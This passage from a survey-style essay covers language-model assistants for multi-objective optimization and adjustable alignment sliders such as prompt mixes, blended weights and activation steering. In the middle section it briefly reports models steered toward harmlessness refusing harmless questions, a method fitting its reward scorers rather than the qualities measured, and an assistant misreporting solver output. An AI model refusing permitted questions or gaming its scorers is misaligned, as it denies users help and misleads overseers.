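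The 288 minutes reached after the second request wasn't the minimum, because the weights still gave the other objectives some influence, but a user could reasonably have believed it was. ParetoChat chose the right formula only when the user named it, which few people outside operations research could do. Even then, the last solution was worse than the one before it, which had six minutes less pickup delay and was otherwise the same. This happened because the solver uses the company's algorithm, which doesn't guarantee the best result, but the user could easily have wrongly concluded that naming the method makes things worse.

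The translation from request to formula was also inconsistent, so the wording of a request was not enough to predict the formula. Earlier in the same session, a request to minimize the travel time to pickup points had led straight to priorities. In a session for another city, "now minimize delivery delay" led to priorities, while "now minimize pickup duration" led to a weighted sum.

Even when every figure on the screen is correct, this error gives the user a false idea of what is possible. Unlike with an error in the displayed frontier, checking the fare or the delay won't reveal it, because it concerns a solution the user never saw.

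A user study suggests that the confusion is common. In *I Want It That Way*, Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) had ten people schedule meetings through MeetMate, a chat program that combines a language model with an optimizer. Participants couldn't tell whether the program had misunderstood a preference or was unable to act on it. One suspected that they had "asked it wrong" and tried other words. Another complained of having to write the same preference in four different ways. A third example involved a participant who wanted to meet between two and three o'clock because it would be sunny. MeetMate refused because it had no weather data, although it needed only the time the participant had given.

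Ceyhan's safeguard is to show users the formula so they can correct it. This helps users who know that a weight of 0.8 doesn't produce a minimum. For other users, the assistant would have to explain the formula in plain words, for example by saying that it looked for a low delivery delay but also gave some importance to the couriers' travel time. Three of MeetMate's ten users missed the explanations on their screens, so even a clear explanation may go unread.

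An assistant can also check results without relying on the user by comparing them with the ideal point. If a user asks for the cheapest trip and the result is B at €220, the assistant can see that the ideal value is €180, so something has gone wrong. Computing the ideal point takes one solver run per objective, but an unreliable solver may get it wrong too. The assistant should also reply differently depending on whether no plan meets the limits, the solver has failed to find one, or the assistant isn't sure what the user means.

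### How much to leave to the language model

When a language model misreads a request, the damage depends on what the model is allowed to decide. The damage is small in *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction*, where an optimizer first proposes several promising designs and the language model picks the one that best fits the designer's request. A misreading wastes one test on a design that was promising anyway. In the user studies, people felt more in control with this system than with one that made all the suggestions itself. However, a request can't produce a design that the optimizer hasn't already proposed.

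In *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the user comments freely on the results so far. A language model then compares pairs of these results and judges, from everything the user has written, which one the user would prefer. A surrogate model, again a Gaussian process, learns from these judgments. The program uses the surrogate's predictions to choose the next candidates, so a few wrong judgments count as noise and don't decide the search.

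This design is appealing because one sentence from the user can settle many comparisons. For example, if a traveller says they have to arrive within seven hours and otherwise want to spend as little as possible, a language model can work out that C is better than D, D is better than E, and all three are better than A and B. That settles nine of the ten possible comparisons among the five plans.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this on ten combinations of problems and preferences, including car safety, indoor climate and the design of neural networks. LILO could do better with one message per round than programs that received 8 to 16 comparisons or exact scores per round. Its advantage was largest at the start and faded as the other programs collected more answers. Two versions that let the language model choose the next candidates often started well but improved little. Asking the language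 model to compare two results worked better than asking it for a score.

These results come entirely from simulations. The simulated user was another language model that had been given a written description of its own value function, so its messages could specify from the start which objectives mattered and how much. A person who is still finding out what they want would write less informative messages, so a message from a person is probably worth less than the 8 to 16 comparisons estimated in the simulations.

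In other systems, the language model can change the problem itself. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) measured the drawbacks of this freedom. The task was to assign each of ten San Francisco schools one of three start times. The schedule should stay close to current times and avoid having too many pupils start at once, which would require more buses. A language model played 436 parents, principals and officials, each with a hidden value function and a preferred start time for one school. Half spoke vaguely ("mornings are hard for families") and half in numbers. Each talked with eight versions of the assistant, for a total of 3,488 conversations.

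All the versions in this table ran on GPT-4.1.

| What the assistant could do | Conversations that found a best schedule |
|---|---|
| Write its own code, with no information about the schools | 31.4% |
| Write code, with a description of the problem | 50.2% |
| The same, with the solver's output turned into a readable schedule | 54.8% |
| Use four fixed commands, with the description and readable schedules | 65.1% |

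The fixed commands set or forbid a school's start time, change a weight, limit an objective, or remove an earlier limit. Unlike code the assistant writes freely, they can't break the problem. In one conversation, an assistant that wrote code offered to leave some schools without a start time to show how tight the schedule was. The simulated principal agreed, and the assistant exempted one school from the rule that every school needs a start time. A real principal would have been unlikely to notice how this affected the results. Assistants that received the solver's raw output sometimes misread it and presented a schedule the solver had never produced.

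The assistant with fixed commands could also report clearly when two requests could not both be met. When a simulated principal wanted a 9:30 start and less disruption elsewhere, the assistant replied that an average change below 16 minutes was impossible with that start time. It offered to relax the 16-minute limit or try an earlier start. The principal had asked only for "a bit" less disruption, so the limit was the assistant's interpretation, but the principal could change it because the reply included the number.

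Better language models reduce but don't remove the need for such restrictions. With GPT-5, the assistant that had no information about the schools found a best schedule in 44.7% of conversations, while the one with fixed commands did so in 63.3%, about the same as before. Drossman and colleagues designed the commands and instructions for GPT-4.1 and think adapting them to GPT-5 could bring further gains.

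The experiment also supports steering through conversation rather than making a single request. With fixed commands and GPT-4.1, the assistant found a best schedule in 65.1% of cases with whole conversations, but only 16.7% when the simulated user could send just one message. The rate was 26.3% when that message was supposed to contain everything the user wanted. Simulated users who used numbers did better than vague ones, at 73.4% compared with 56.9%.

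Part of the gain comes from having more attempts. Drossman and colleagues counted the best schedule that came up at any point, and the simulated user had a built-in check that showed when a schedule couldn't be improved. A person has no such check and might keep asking for changes after seeing the best schedule, without recognizing it.

MeetMate gives its language model similar freedom, but works with real users. The model writes a short piece of code for each preference to check whether a meeting time satisfies it. It also ranks the preferences by how strongly the user words them, so "I need" comes ahead of "if possible". The optimizer always satisfies a higher-ranked preference before a lower one, so MeetMate never learns a tradeoff rate, such as how much later a meeting could be in exchange for one more colleague attending.

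Lawless and colleagues tested the code on preferences that people had written while scheduling their own meetings. With GPT-4, about 96% of the meeting times that the code accepted satisfied the preference, and the code accepted 94% of the meeting times that it should have. MeetMate's check for whether it had enough information to handle a preference was right only about 80% of the time.

In the sessions with ten people, which used the older GPT-3, the researchers counted 14 errors. Six were faulty code, such as code for a meeting before eleven o'clock when the user had asked for one after eleven. In two cases, MeetMate and the user meant different things by a word such as "afternoon". Three were wrong decisions about whether MeetMate could handle a preference, two were failures to address part of a request, and one was a change to the wrong preference. Newer models should make far fewer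 coding mistakes. Differences over the meaning of "afternoon" will remain because the request doesn't specify the hours, so the assistant has to ask or state its assumption.

The researchers deliberately made most of the tasks difficult, so these 14 errors can't be used to estimate a typical error rate. But they show how users react to errors. When the code reversed one participant's request to meet within 24 hours, the participant didn't suspect a mistake and made up a theory of how MeetMate calculated the 24 hours.

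In *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the language model makes the choice itself. The user describes their preferences once, and the program returns one option from a long list without the user steering. One version, LISTEN-U, has the model set weights, look at the option with the highest weighted sum, and revise the weights. The other, LISTEN-T, runs a tournament in which the model picks a winner from each of several random batches, then chooses among the winners.

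The tests used four lists, one of 77 headphones, two of flights (216 and 903), and one of 4,938 university exam schedules. For each list, a person with experience of the task wrote a description and ranked 11 to 16 favourites. Both versions of the method mostly did better than random choice, equal weights, or showing the language model the whole list at once.

To predict when weights would work, Jovine and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the winning option was among the person's favourites. The share was 34% for the shorter list of flights but only 0.15% for the exam schedules. A traveller who would accept only plan C would have a share of zero. When the researchers replaced the firm requirements for headphones with softer wishes, the share rose from 5.5% to 24%, and LISTEN-U did much better. LISTEN-T did well with both descriptions. A language model that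 has to express everything as weights therefore has trouble with firm limits, which people find easy to state.

Jovine and colleagues also asked four other people to choose from the same descriptions. Some picked options that the person who wrote the description ranked very highly, but many of their top choices weren't among the writer's favourites. Four people are too few for a firm comparison with the programs. Still, if people who read the same description choose such different options, a better language model can't fully solve the problem. The missing information has to come from the user, for example through reactions to actual options.

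The language model may also rely less on the description than it seems to. When the researchers removed the preferences from the prompt, results with the Llama model generally got worse. With the smaller Gemini model, they mostly showed no clear change. A model can choose well just by picking an option most people would like, so an assistant's developers should check that its suggestions change when the user's wishes do.

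### Words, numbers and sliders

Conversation lets users express the widest range of preferences. Before building MeetMate, Lawless and colleagues had 64 employees of a technology company keep a diary of the meetings they scheduled. The 211 preferences they recorded included leaving before school pickup, keeping a gap between meetings, and treating some colleagues as essential. No form could list all such preferences in advance. Similarly, a traveller can ask to avoid a long wait at night even if there is no slider for it. The assistant still needs data on waiting times, and in ParetoChat, waiting would already have to be one of the objectives.

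In the same diaries, 57% of people didn't say in their first request how long the meeting should last, and 28% gave no time frame. MeetMate therefore collects the basic facts in a form before the chat begins. Several users wanted the form to cover more, such as working hours and which attendees were essential. One said that putting constraints into words "can get tiring".

Numbers are more precise than sentences. Starting from plan D, "a bit cheaper" could mean C, which saves €30, or B, which saves €120. A reference point also returns the same plan every time, as long as the list and the scaling don't change, while the same sentence may lead to a different formula the next day, as it did in the courier sessions.

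Sliders do best at small corrections. A MeetMate user who wanted to move a meeting from 2:45 to 3:00 asked for it to start "at the bottom of the hour" and got a new suggestion for 11:00. By contrast, moving a slider slightly on a smooth frontier changes the result only slightly, though the user has to know which objective to move.

User studies comparing conversational and graphical interfaces don't show a clear winner. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard. Eight participants had more confidence in the chatbot, eight in the dashboard, and four in both. Which one worked better depended on how directly it led to an answer, how easily people could check that answer, and what skills they had. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which natural language became less appealing as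 people repeated a task and learned the graphical interface. Much of that research predates current language models, and in a more recent study covered by the same review, conversational agents beat a graphical statistics program on every measure.

An assistant can combine the two by showing the user's current request as numbers on the screen. When the user says eight hours is too long and about €300 is all right, the assistant fills in €300 and 7 hours, and marks the 7 as a guess. The user can correct it to 6.5 with one tap, or type that they also want to avoid changing trains. The design program described above already works partly like this, with a text box for requests next to sliders that show the values the system has chosen. With this combination, the user's words only have to get the numbers roughly right, and the user can spot a misread request from a wrong number before the solver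 runs.

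## Sliders on the model itself

An assistant also makes tradeoffs in how it answers. A traveller who asks about a museum may want one sentence or a full page, and an answer that covers everything can't also be short. Caution similarly conflicts with helpfulness. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, asked a language model at three settings which animals a person can hunt for fun. Set entirely to helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, elk and others. With helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, it also advised checking local laws and getting a licence. Set entirely to harmlessness, it refused to answer.

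Developers usually fix this balance during training, so every user gets the same one. If they make it adjustable, the user changes the model that writes the plans, rather than choosing among finished ones.

### Where a slider can act

Training often relies on reward models, programs that score answers for a quality such as helpfulness. Most learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. To train for a mix of two scores, *r*₁ and *r*₂, a developer can maximize *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The obvious way to build a slider is to train a separate model for each position. Lee and colleagues needed eleven training runs for eleven positions. Since 2023, researchers have looked for methods that require less computation.

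| What the slider changes | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Maximize the average of *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ over many mixes, with the mix written in the prompt | One model trained on many mixes |
| The model's parameters *θ* | *θ* = *w*₁*θ*₁ + *w*₂*θ*₂ | One trained model per score |
| The probability *p* of each next word | *p* proportional to *p*₁^*w*₁ × *p*₂^*w*₂ | One trained model per score, all running at once |
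| The model's activations *h* | *h*′ = *h* + *αv* | Access to the model's internals |

With the first approach, a prompt might begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Training rewards each answer according to the mix in its prompt, so the model learns to follow the numbers. Rewards-in-Context (2024) instead put target scores in the prompt and trained the model to imitate answers that had received such scores.

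Rewarded Soups, from 2023, trains one model for each score and then averages the models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This works only if the average of good models is also a good model, which isn't guaranteed.

A 2024 method runs the models side by side and combines their predictions for each next word. Suppose that after the first sentence of an answer, a model trained for completeness has a 99% chance of continuing and one trained for brevity has a 1% chance. With equal weights, the method gives continuing and stopping the same score, √(0.99 × 0.01), so each has a 50% chance after rescaling.

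Multiplying probabilities has a better justification than averaging parameters. With the usual drift penalty, of strength *β*, the best model for a score *r* gives each answer its original probability times e^(*r*/*β*), rescaled. Raising two such models' probabilities to the powers *w*₁ and *w*₂ and multiplying them gives the original probability times e^((*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂)/*β*), which is the best model for the weighted mix of the two scores. This is exact for whole answers but only approximate when the program combines the models word by word.

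The last approach changes activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes each word. Researchers look for a direction *v* that separates text with a trait from text without it, then add *αv* to the activations while the model writes. The slider sets *α*, the size of the change, and there is no score to maximize.

### What the measured frontiers show

Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, puts the mix in the prompt. Earlier methods of this kind drew the training mixes from a fixed distribution, while MAESTRO keeps shifting its training toward the mixes on which the model currently does worst. The comparison used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and measured each frontier by its hypervolume. With two scores, this is the area between the frontier and a point that is bad on both, so larger is better.

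| Method | Training time (GPU hours) | Area, harmlessness and helpfulness | Area, humour and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO (mix in the prompt) | 9.0 | 10.6 | 8.9 |
| Bone Soups (blended parameters, 2025) | at least 18.8 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Rewarded Soups (blended parameters) | 18.5 | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| Panacea (mix built into the model's layers, 2024) | 20.4 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| Rewards-in-Context (target scores in the prompt) | 20.1 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

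The training times are for harmlessness and helpfulness. Training a separate model for each of the eleven mixes took 102 GPU hours, and MAESTRO's frontier matched or exceeded the one from those models. The last column is close to a tradeoff between brevity and completeness, because the humour score is higher for short, casual replies and the helpfulness score is higher for long, detailed ones.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, also train a single model. Their method, MOC, raises the weighted score but also penalizes the model when its scores end up too far from the requested mix. On humour and helpfulness, MOC covered an area of 14.2, compared with 6.8 for the best older method. On harmlessness and helpfulness, it covered 10.2, compared with 9.3. Its results also followed the order of the slider settings perfectly, while those of Rewards-in-Context did not. MOC's areas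 can't be compared with those in Lee and colleagues' study, because the corner used there depends on which methods were tested, and MOC was not one of them.

A user could also type the mix into an ordinary model. When Lee and colleagues tried this with the model they had started from, the answers barely changed, while a trained model covered a range four to five times as wide. Prompting did better in *MATO* (2026), where methods that only stated the preferences in the prompt generally scored higher than trained ones, but their results were badly spread along the frontier. So prompting may produce good answers but still work poorly as a slider. MATO's own method combines predictions word by word, adjusting the weights as the text grows, and achieved both high scores and a good spread.

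### Back to weights

Most of these sliders set weights, so they have the same problem with stated importance that led researchers to interactive methods. The effect of "50% helpful" depends on the units of the scores, even though it sounds like an amount of helpfulness. MAESTRO trains on the raw scores, so doubling the helpfulness scorer's range would change what "50% helpful" does, just as switching from hours to minutes changed the booking. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that users seldom state explicit weights and that they expect a model to adapt quickly as they interact with it.

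A weighted sum also misses any solution in a dent, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee covers only the part of the frontier that a weighted sum can reach. A model can fill a dent on average by mixing two kinds of answer, as the travel office mixed its trips, but that doesn't help a user who reads only one answer. In the example above, equal weights make half the answers stop after one sentence while the other half carry on, so the average length is moderate even though possibly no single answer is. The frontiers in these studies are averages over whole test sets, so a user can't tell from them how moving the slider will change the answer on the screen.

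The extra penalty that He and colleagues use in MOC works more like a reference point. They illustrate it with a simulated fisherman who can fish or gather wood. Training on a weighted sum tended to produce a fisherman who did mostly one or the other, whereas MOC followed the requested proportions. However, the penalty uses squared distance from the target, so it also penalizes scores above the target. Goal programming has the same flaw, and in MOC only the weighted score rewards exceeding the target.

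### Equal steps, unequal changes

Suppose the slider for combining predictions has five evenly spaced positions.

| Weight on completeness | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of carrying on after the first sentence | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

The first step adds 8 percentage points and the second adds 41. A user who moves the slider a little from either end may think it's broken and then overshoot.

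Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, correct this by spacing the positions evenly along the frontier. Let Φ(*w*) be the share of the frontier's length that the solution has covered when the weight reaches *w*. For *N* equal steps, position *n* gets the weight

*wₙ* = Φ⁻¹(*n*/*N*)

In the example, this puts the five positions at weights of 0, 0.38, 0.5, 0.62 and 1. Developers usually don't know Φ in advance, so the program starts with evenly spaced weights, measures the gaps between the results, updates its estimate of Φ and repeats.

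Jiang and colleagues tested this on a very small model that summarizes Reddit posts, with separate scores for each summary's quality and its faithfulness to the post. With even weights, the largest step along the frontier was 5.9 times as long as the smallest. With blended parameters it was 161 times as long, and with the correction it was 2.9 times as long. The 2.9 figure is uncertain because it varied widely between batches of 64 prompts. The correction also covers only two objectives so far.

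A slider can move in even steps without following the frontier. In a treasure-hunting game that Jiang and colleagues also used, blending parameters gave the most even steps of all the methods, but the solutions lay well short of the frontier. A user would have found that slider smooth but got less treasure than was available for the same travel time.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

A reward model's score is only a learned stand-in for what the user cares about, so it can't be checked the way a booking assistant can check a fare with the carrier. When the slider was set toward harmlessness, the models in Lee and colleagues' comparison refused to answer questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are. The harmlessness scorer used in training rated these refusals highly, but a second scorer, not used in training, penalized them.

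According to the training scores, a user who moves the slider toward harmlessness trades some helpfulness for harmlessness. According to the second set of scorers, both qualities get worse in that half of the range, so the frontier the user sees is not the true one. The problem didn't arise with a second set of prompts, which really were harmful, so refusing them was right. A developer who tested the slider only on those prompts would have missed the problem.

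The choice of scorer also affected which method looked good. Under the new scorers, MAESTRO kept its lead, but the frontier of Rewards-in-Context collapsed. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the scorers it trained on rather than the qualities they were meant to measure.

A slider can also have no tradeoff to control. On a summarizing task, Lee and colleagues paired a faithfulness score with a summary score that ranked answers almost independently of it. MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every setting. Even separate models for each mix of the two scores differed only slightly, so the problem was the pair of scores. An interface should hide such a slider, since users will otherwise keep adjusting it and wonder what they are missing.

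Human ratings can show how far to trust automatic scores. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people for text steered toward different emotions. The correlation between human and automatic ratings of quality averaged 0.78 but ranged from 0.16 to 0.99. So an automatic score that works well for one slider may be nearly useless for another.

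### Pushing too hard on the activations

Changing activations lets one model have many sliders without retraining, but the sliders can interfere with each other and damage the text. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) measured both problems using sliders for the Big Five personality traits. For each trait, they trained a simple classifier to separate the activations for high-trait and low-trait text, and used the direction that separated them as *v*.

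A direction learned from the unsteered model may no longer fit once another slider has shifted the activations. Hoppe and colleagues therefore learned the directions one after another, each time including activations that the earlier sliders had shifted by random amounts. For each trait, they also chose the layer of the model that most clearly separated high levels of the trait from low ones.

They then asked Llama 3 8B for more extraversion, more neuroticism and less agreeableness at once. The model wrote short answers to a 44-item personality questionnaire, and GPT-4 scored them from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a sharp rise often means the text is becoming incoherent.

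| Sliders | Perplexity (lower is better) | Extraversion (higher wanted) | Neuroticism (higher wanted) | Agreeableness (lower wanted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Learned independently | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
| Learned in sequence | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |
| With randomly chosen layers | 14.79 | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 |

The sliders learned in sequence beat the independent ones in every column, so a user of the independent sliders is far from the frontier. The independent sliders nearly tripled perplexity and produced little of the requested personality. Choosing the layers at random raised perplexity slightly more than the full method did and produced almost none of the requested personality.

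Compared with no steering, the sequential sliders produced more of the requested traits but raised perplexity by 46%. Part of that increase may come from the personality itself, since an excitable character writes less predictable sentences. But a score for the quality of the generated text also fell by 23%. In one example, the steered model answered a statement about having few artistic interests by calling itself "a total diva", which doesn't address the statement. Two standard tests of knowledge and common sense showed no change, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the drop in quality.

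The user never sees this tradeoff, because coherence has no slider or number on the screen. Hoppe and colleagues limit each slider to a range in which perplexity rises by less than 50% and the quality score drops by less than 25%. The combination in the table is close to both limits. They also note that the safe range for each slider shrinks as more traits are active, so fixed end points that are safe when one slider is active can be unsafe when three are.

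*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that as *α* increases, a trait grows stronger, peaks and then weakens. A setting beyond the peak produces the same amount of the trait as some gentler setting. If the text keeps getting less coherent as *α* increases, the gentler setting is better because it gives the same amount of the trait with more coherent text. The slider should therefore stop at or before the peak.

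### Style sliders that users didn't ask for

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) derives its sliders from variation among the model's own drafts, whereas in the designs above someone has to decide what the sliders control. For each writing request, it generates 30 drafts and finds up to three directions in which the drafts' activations differ most. A second language model compares drafts from the two ends of each direction and names the slider. For example, a request for an urgent message about a production crash led to sliders for urgency, formality and directness.

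While the model writes, the program changes each activation to

*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| × (*α*₁*v*₁ + *α*₂*v*₂ + *α*₃*v*₃)

where |*h*| is the activation's length, each *v* has length 1, and each *α* runs from −1.5 to 1.5. At the end of a slider, the shift is one and a half times as long as the activation itself.

Sixteen people with prompting experience revised five drafts with the sliders and the same five by prompting the same model. Half used the sliders first. All the participants rated the effort on seven-point scales.

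| Median | Prompting | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success | 6 | 6 |
| Time per task | 5.7 min | 3.2 min |

All 16 participants rated mental demand and frustration lower with the sliders. They also agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One person had struggled to describe the discomfort they wanted in a storm scene and then found it in a slider called "Dissonance". These results support the idea that people form some preferences only when they see the options, but the evidence is weakened because participants were judging afterwards what they would have thought of. Mallavarapu and Gu asked them to write down their intended changes before the sliders appeared, but report only examples of these, not a count of how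 often the sliders offered changes that participants hadn't written down.

The comparison also can't separate the benefit of discovering the sliders from the benefit of having sliders at all. In a small follow-up, eight other people compared the names of the discovered sliders with names suggested by another language model, without knowing which were which and without moving any sliders. They preferred the discovered set in 21 of 32 comparisons. They found the individual sliders about equally useful, but the discovered ones surprised them more often.

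Although the sliders took less effort, participants were evenly split on which method they would use for their own writing, with eight choosing sliders and eight choosing prompting. Several wanted both, which the full program allows but the experiment did not. Participants were also lukewarm about whether a slider changed only what its name described, and 13 of the 16 used a view that highlighted the changes in the text.

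DimSteer's sliders aren't tied to measured objectives. Each one shows a name, its current strength, sample text from both ends and how much of the variation among the 30 drafts it accounts for, but not how much clarity or accuracy a user gives up for more urgency. The experiment also didn't include a blind assessment of the final texts, so it can't show whether people were moving along a frontier or accepting worse drafts with less effort, though they felt about equally successful both ways.

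Each slider change took 14.9 seconds on average, far longer than the couple of seconds that designers of navigation methods allow. Users typically made 4.5 changes per task, so they spent about a third of their time waiting. Faster hardware would help, but the program still has to write a new draft for every new position. It can't blend finished drafts the way radiotherapy software blends plans. The computation needed to write all the drafts in advance also grows quickly, since three sliders with five positions each need 125 drafts.

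### Adding a reference point

A developer could hide an adjustable model's weights and let users ask for the results they want. The developer would first run the model at several settings on typical questions and measure things that users understand. For the tradeoff between brevity and completeness, these could be the number of words and the share of key points covered.

| Weight on completeness | Words | Key points covered |
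|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 60 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 150 | 65% |
| 0.75 | 290 | 90% |
| 1 | 400 | 95% |

Suppose a user wishes for 200 words and 80% of the key points. The achievement function divides each shortfall by its range, 360 words or 65 percentage points. Of the weights already measured, 0.5 is the best match because its larger shortfall is only 0.23, with 0.75 close behind at 0.25. Unlike a list of flights, this slider has settings in between, so the developer could also measure a weight of 0.6, which might give 210 words and 77%, for a shortfall of only 0.05. The user would see those two figures next to the wish and could change either one. No one would need to know what a weight of 0.6 means, and uneven steps in the weight would no longer matter.

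The table gives only averages, so the program should also measure each answer it writes. It can count the words exactly, but it needs another model to judge which points are covered, and that judgment can be wrong. If the program writes many answers and shows the one with the best score, the optimizer's curse applies again.

When an objective only needs to be good enough, the user or the developer can set a threshold for it. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) improves one objective while keeping the others above a threshold, without retraining the model. On a harmlessness score that ran from −36 to 0, about 90% of responses scoring above −12 were harmless, so pushing the score much higher would have gained little. A developer could keep harmlessness above a threshold like this and let users trade brevity against completeness, much as the throat cancer planners locked the spinal cord limits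 first. But the threshold is only as reliable as the score. A scorer that rewards refusing a question about yogurt would make the assistant less useful without making it safer.

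## What a session reveals about later choices

Most of the methods so far aim to help the user make one good decision, and the session ends once they have made it. To ask fewer questions about next month's trip, an assistant has to work out what the user's choice of plan D implies about their tradeoffs, how far to trust that evidence, and whether it still holds for a different, later trip.

### What follows from choosing D, or C

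Suppose all five plans were on the screen and the user chose D. If the user's value function is linear, D must have the lowest sum of cost and time, with time valued at the user's own price per hour. Each plan the user rejected therefore limits what that price could be.

| Compared with | D is | So an hour is worth |
|---|---|---|
| A | €160 dearer, 6 h faster | at least €26.67 |
| B | €120 dearer, 3 h faster | at least €40 |
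| C | €30 dearer, 1.5 h faster | at least €20 |
| E | €180 cheaper, 1 h slower | at most €180 |

B and E set the tightest limits, so an hour is worth between €40 and €180 to the user. With that range, if the user can save two hours next month for €30 more, the assistant can book the faster trip, because each hour saved costs €15. It can also rule out paying €190 to save one hour. But it can't tell whether the user would pay €60 to save an hour.

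In general, a choice of *x* means that *v*(*x*) ≥ *v*(*y*) for every other plan *y* that the user considered. To apply this result to a new problem, a program also needs something that stays the same across problems. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) assumes that a person's weights stay the same while the costs and times change.

Choosing C doesn't fit this scheme, because no price per hour makes C better than both B and D. The user's values may not be linear, the list may lack something the user cares about, or the choice may have been a slip.

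These explanations lead to different bookings next month. Suppose the choice is between a 7.5-hour trip for €280 and a 6-hour trip for €330. A user who took C because of a seven-hour limit would want the second trip if the limit still applies. A user who took C because it was the fastest plan under €320 would want the first. If the user rejected D because it involves four changes of train, the assistant has to look up how many changes each new trip involves. If the user picked C by mistake, the choice isn't evidence of what they will want next month.

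This ambiguity remains even with a more flexible model. In *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026) fit a decision tree to a person's answers to pairwise comparisons. The tree splits the possible results into ranked regions. A split's score is the share of comparisons with the winner on one side and the loser on the other, minus the share with the sides reversed. A split at seven hours separates C from A and B but not from D and E, while a split at €320 separates C from D and E but not from A and B. Both score 0.5, so the assistant would have to ask which limit mattered.

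### Allowing for mistakes

To keep one slip from excluding the right price, the assistant can again give each price a probability. For choices from a list, a common model makes better plans more likely choices without making them certain. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use this model for robots that learn from people. Applied to the trip, it becomes

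chance of choosing *x* = e^(−*T*(*x*)/*s*) ÷ sum of e^(−*T*(*y*)/*s*) over all plans *y* considered, including *x*

where *T* is a plan's total at a given price per hour and *s* measures how careless the choices are. If *s* is €20, a user comparing two plans whose totals differ by €20 picks the better one 73% of the time. After each choice, the program updates the probability of each price, as in the earlier example with yes-or-no answers.

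The table starts with four equally likely prices. In the last column, the user saw only B, C and D, as in the first session, where the assistant never mentioned E.

| Value of an hour | Before | D chosen from all five | D chosen from B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 25% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| €30 | 25% | 12% | 8% |
| €60 | 25% | 68% | 44% |
| €200 | 25% | 20% | 48% |

If E was also on offer, choosing D makes it less likely that the user values an hour at €200, because someone who does would usually have taken E. If E wasn't on offer, the same choice makes €200 more likely.

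Several methods use noisy choices in this way. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2020) updates a probability distribution over a person's weights after each pairwise answer. *qEUBO* (2023) covers choices among more than two options and recommends the option with the highest expected value given all the answers so far. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) also describes learning from such choices, in data privacy.

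A program that allows for mistakes can miss that its model is wrong. With *s* at €20, a person with linear values picks C at most about 10% of the time, and does so most often if they value an hour at €40. A program that allows only linear values will therefore treat a choice of C as a mistake and move its estimate toward €40, where it would book B or D. Under a linear model, the chance of picking C from two such lists is about 1%, so if the user does this, the program should start to lower its confidence in the model.

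### Which parts of a session count as evidence

A user who moves a slider toward speed may want a faster trip or may just want to see what one costs. Navigation methods encourage this kind of exploration. Suppose the user goes from B to E, which saves four hours but costs €300 more, then looks at the fare and settles on D. If the assistant counts the first move as a preference for E over B, it will infer that the user values an hour at €75 or more. The final choice only supports a value of €40 or more. The assistant can still use exploratory moves to learn which plans the user has seen, which it needs to know to interpret the final choice.

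In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a shopper notices only the expensive packet of peanuts, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet wrongly concludes that this person likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Something similar could happen on a phone that shows only plans A and B until the user scrolls down. A user in a hurry takes B, the faster of the two. If the assistant assumes that the user saw all five plans, it will conclude that an hour is worth at most €40 to them, even if the true figure is €170.

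In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, such mistakes usually did no harm, with a median loss of zero for every type tested. But some losses were much larger, especially when the person hadn't considered the best option and the robot both included options the person had overlooked and left out others they had considered. An assistant can avoid much of this by storing the list as the user saw it, with the fares shown at the time, since later corrections would distort the inference.

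The end of a session is also ambiguous. Some students in Málaga stopped because they couldn't find a satisfactory compromise, and a tired traveller may book D just to finish. The steps that led to D may also have influenced the choice. *ParetoChat* suggests analysing conversation logs afterwards for signs of frustration. An assistant that finds them could treat the final choice as more careless, with a larger *s*, so that choice changes the estimate less.

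### What a minute of answers is worth

Direct questions might be quicker than steering if the only aim were to learn the user's tradeoffs. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018), 50 people compared job offers on behalf of a person described to them. In one minute, they gave about 15 answers when comparing pairs, or 8 to 10 when placing each new offer in a ranking or a group.

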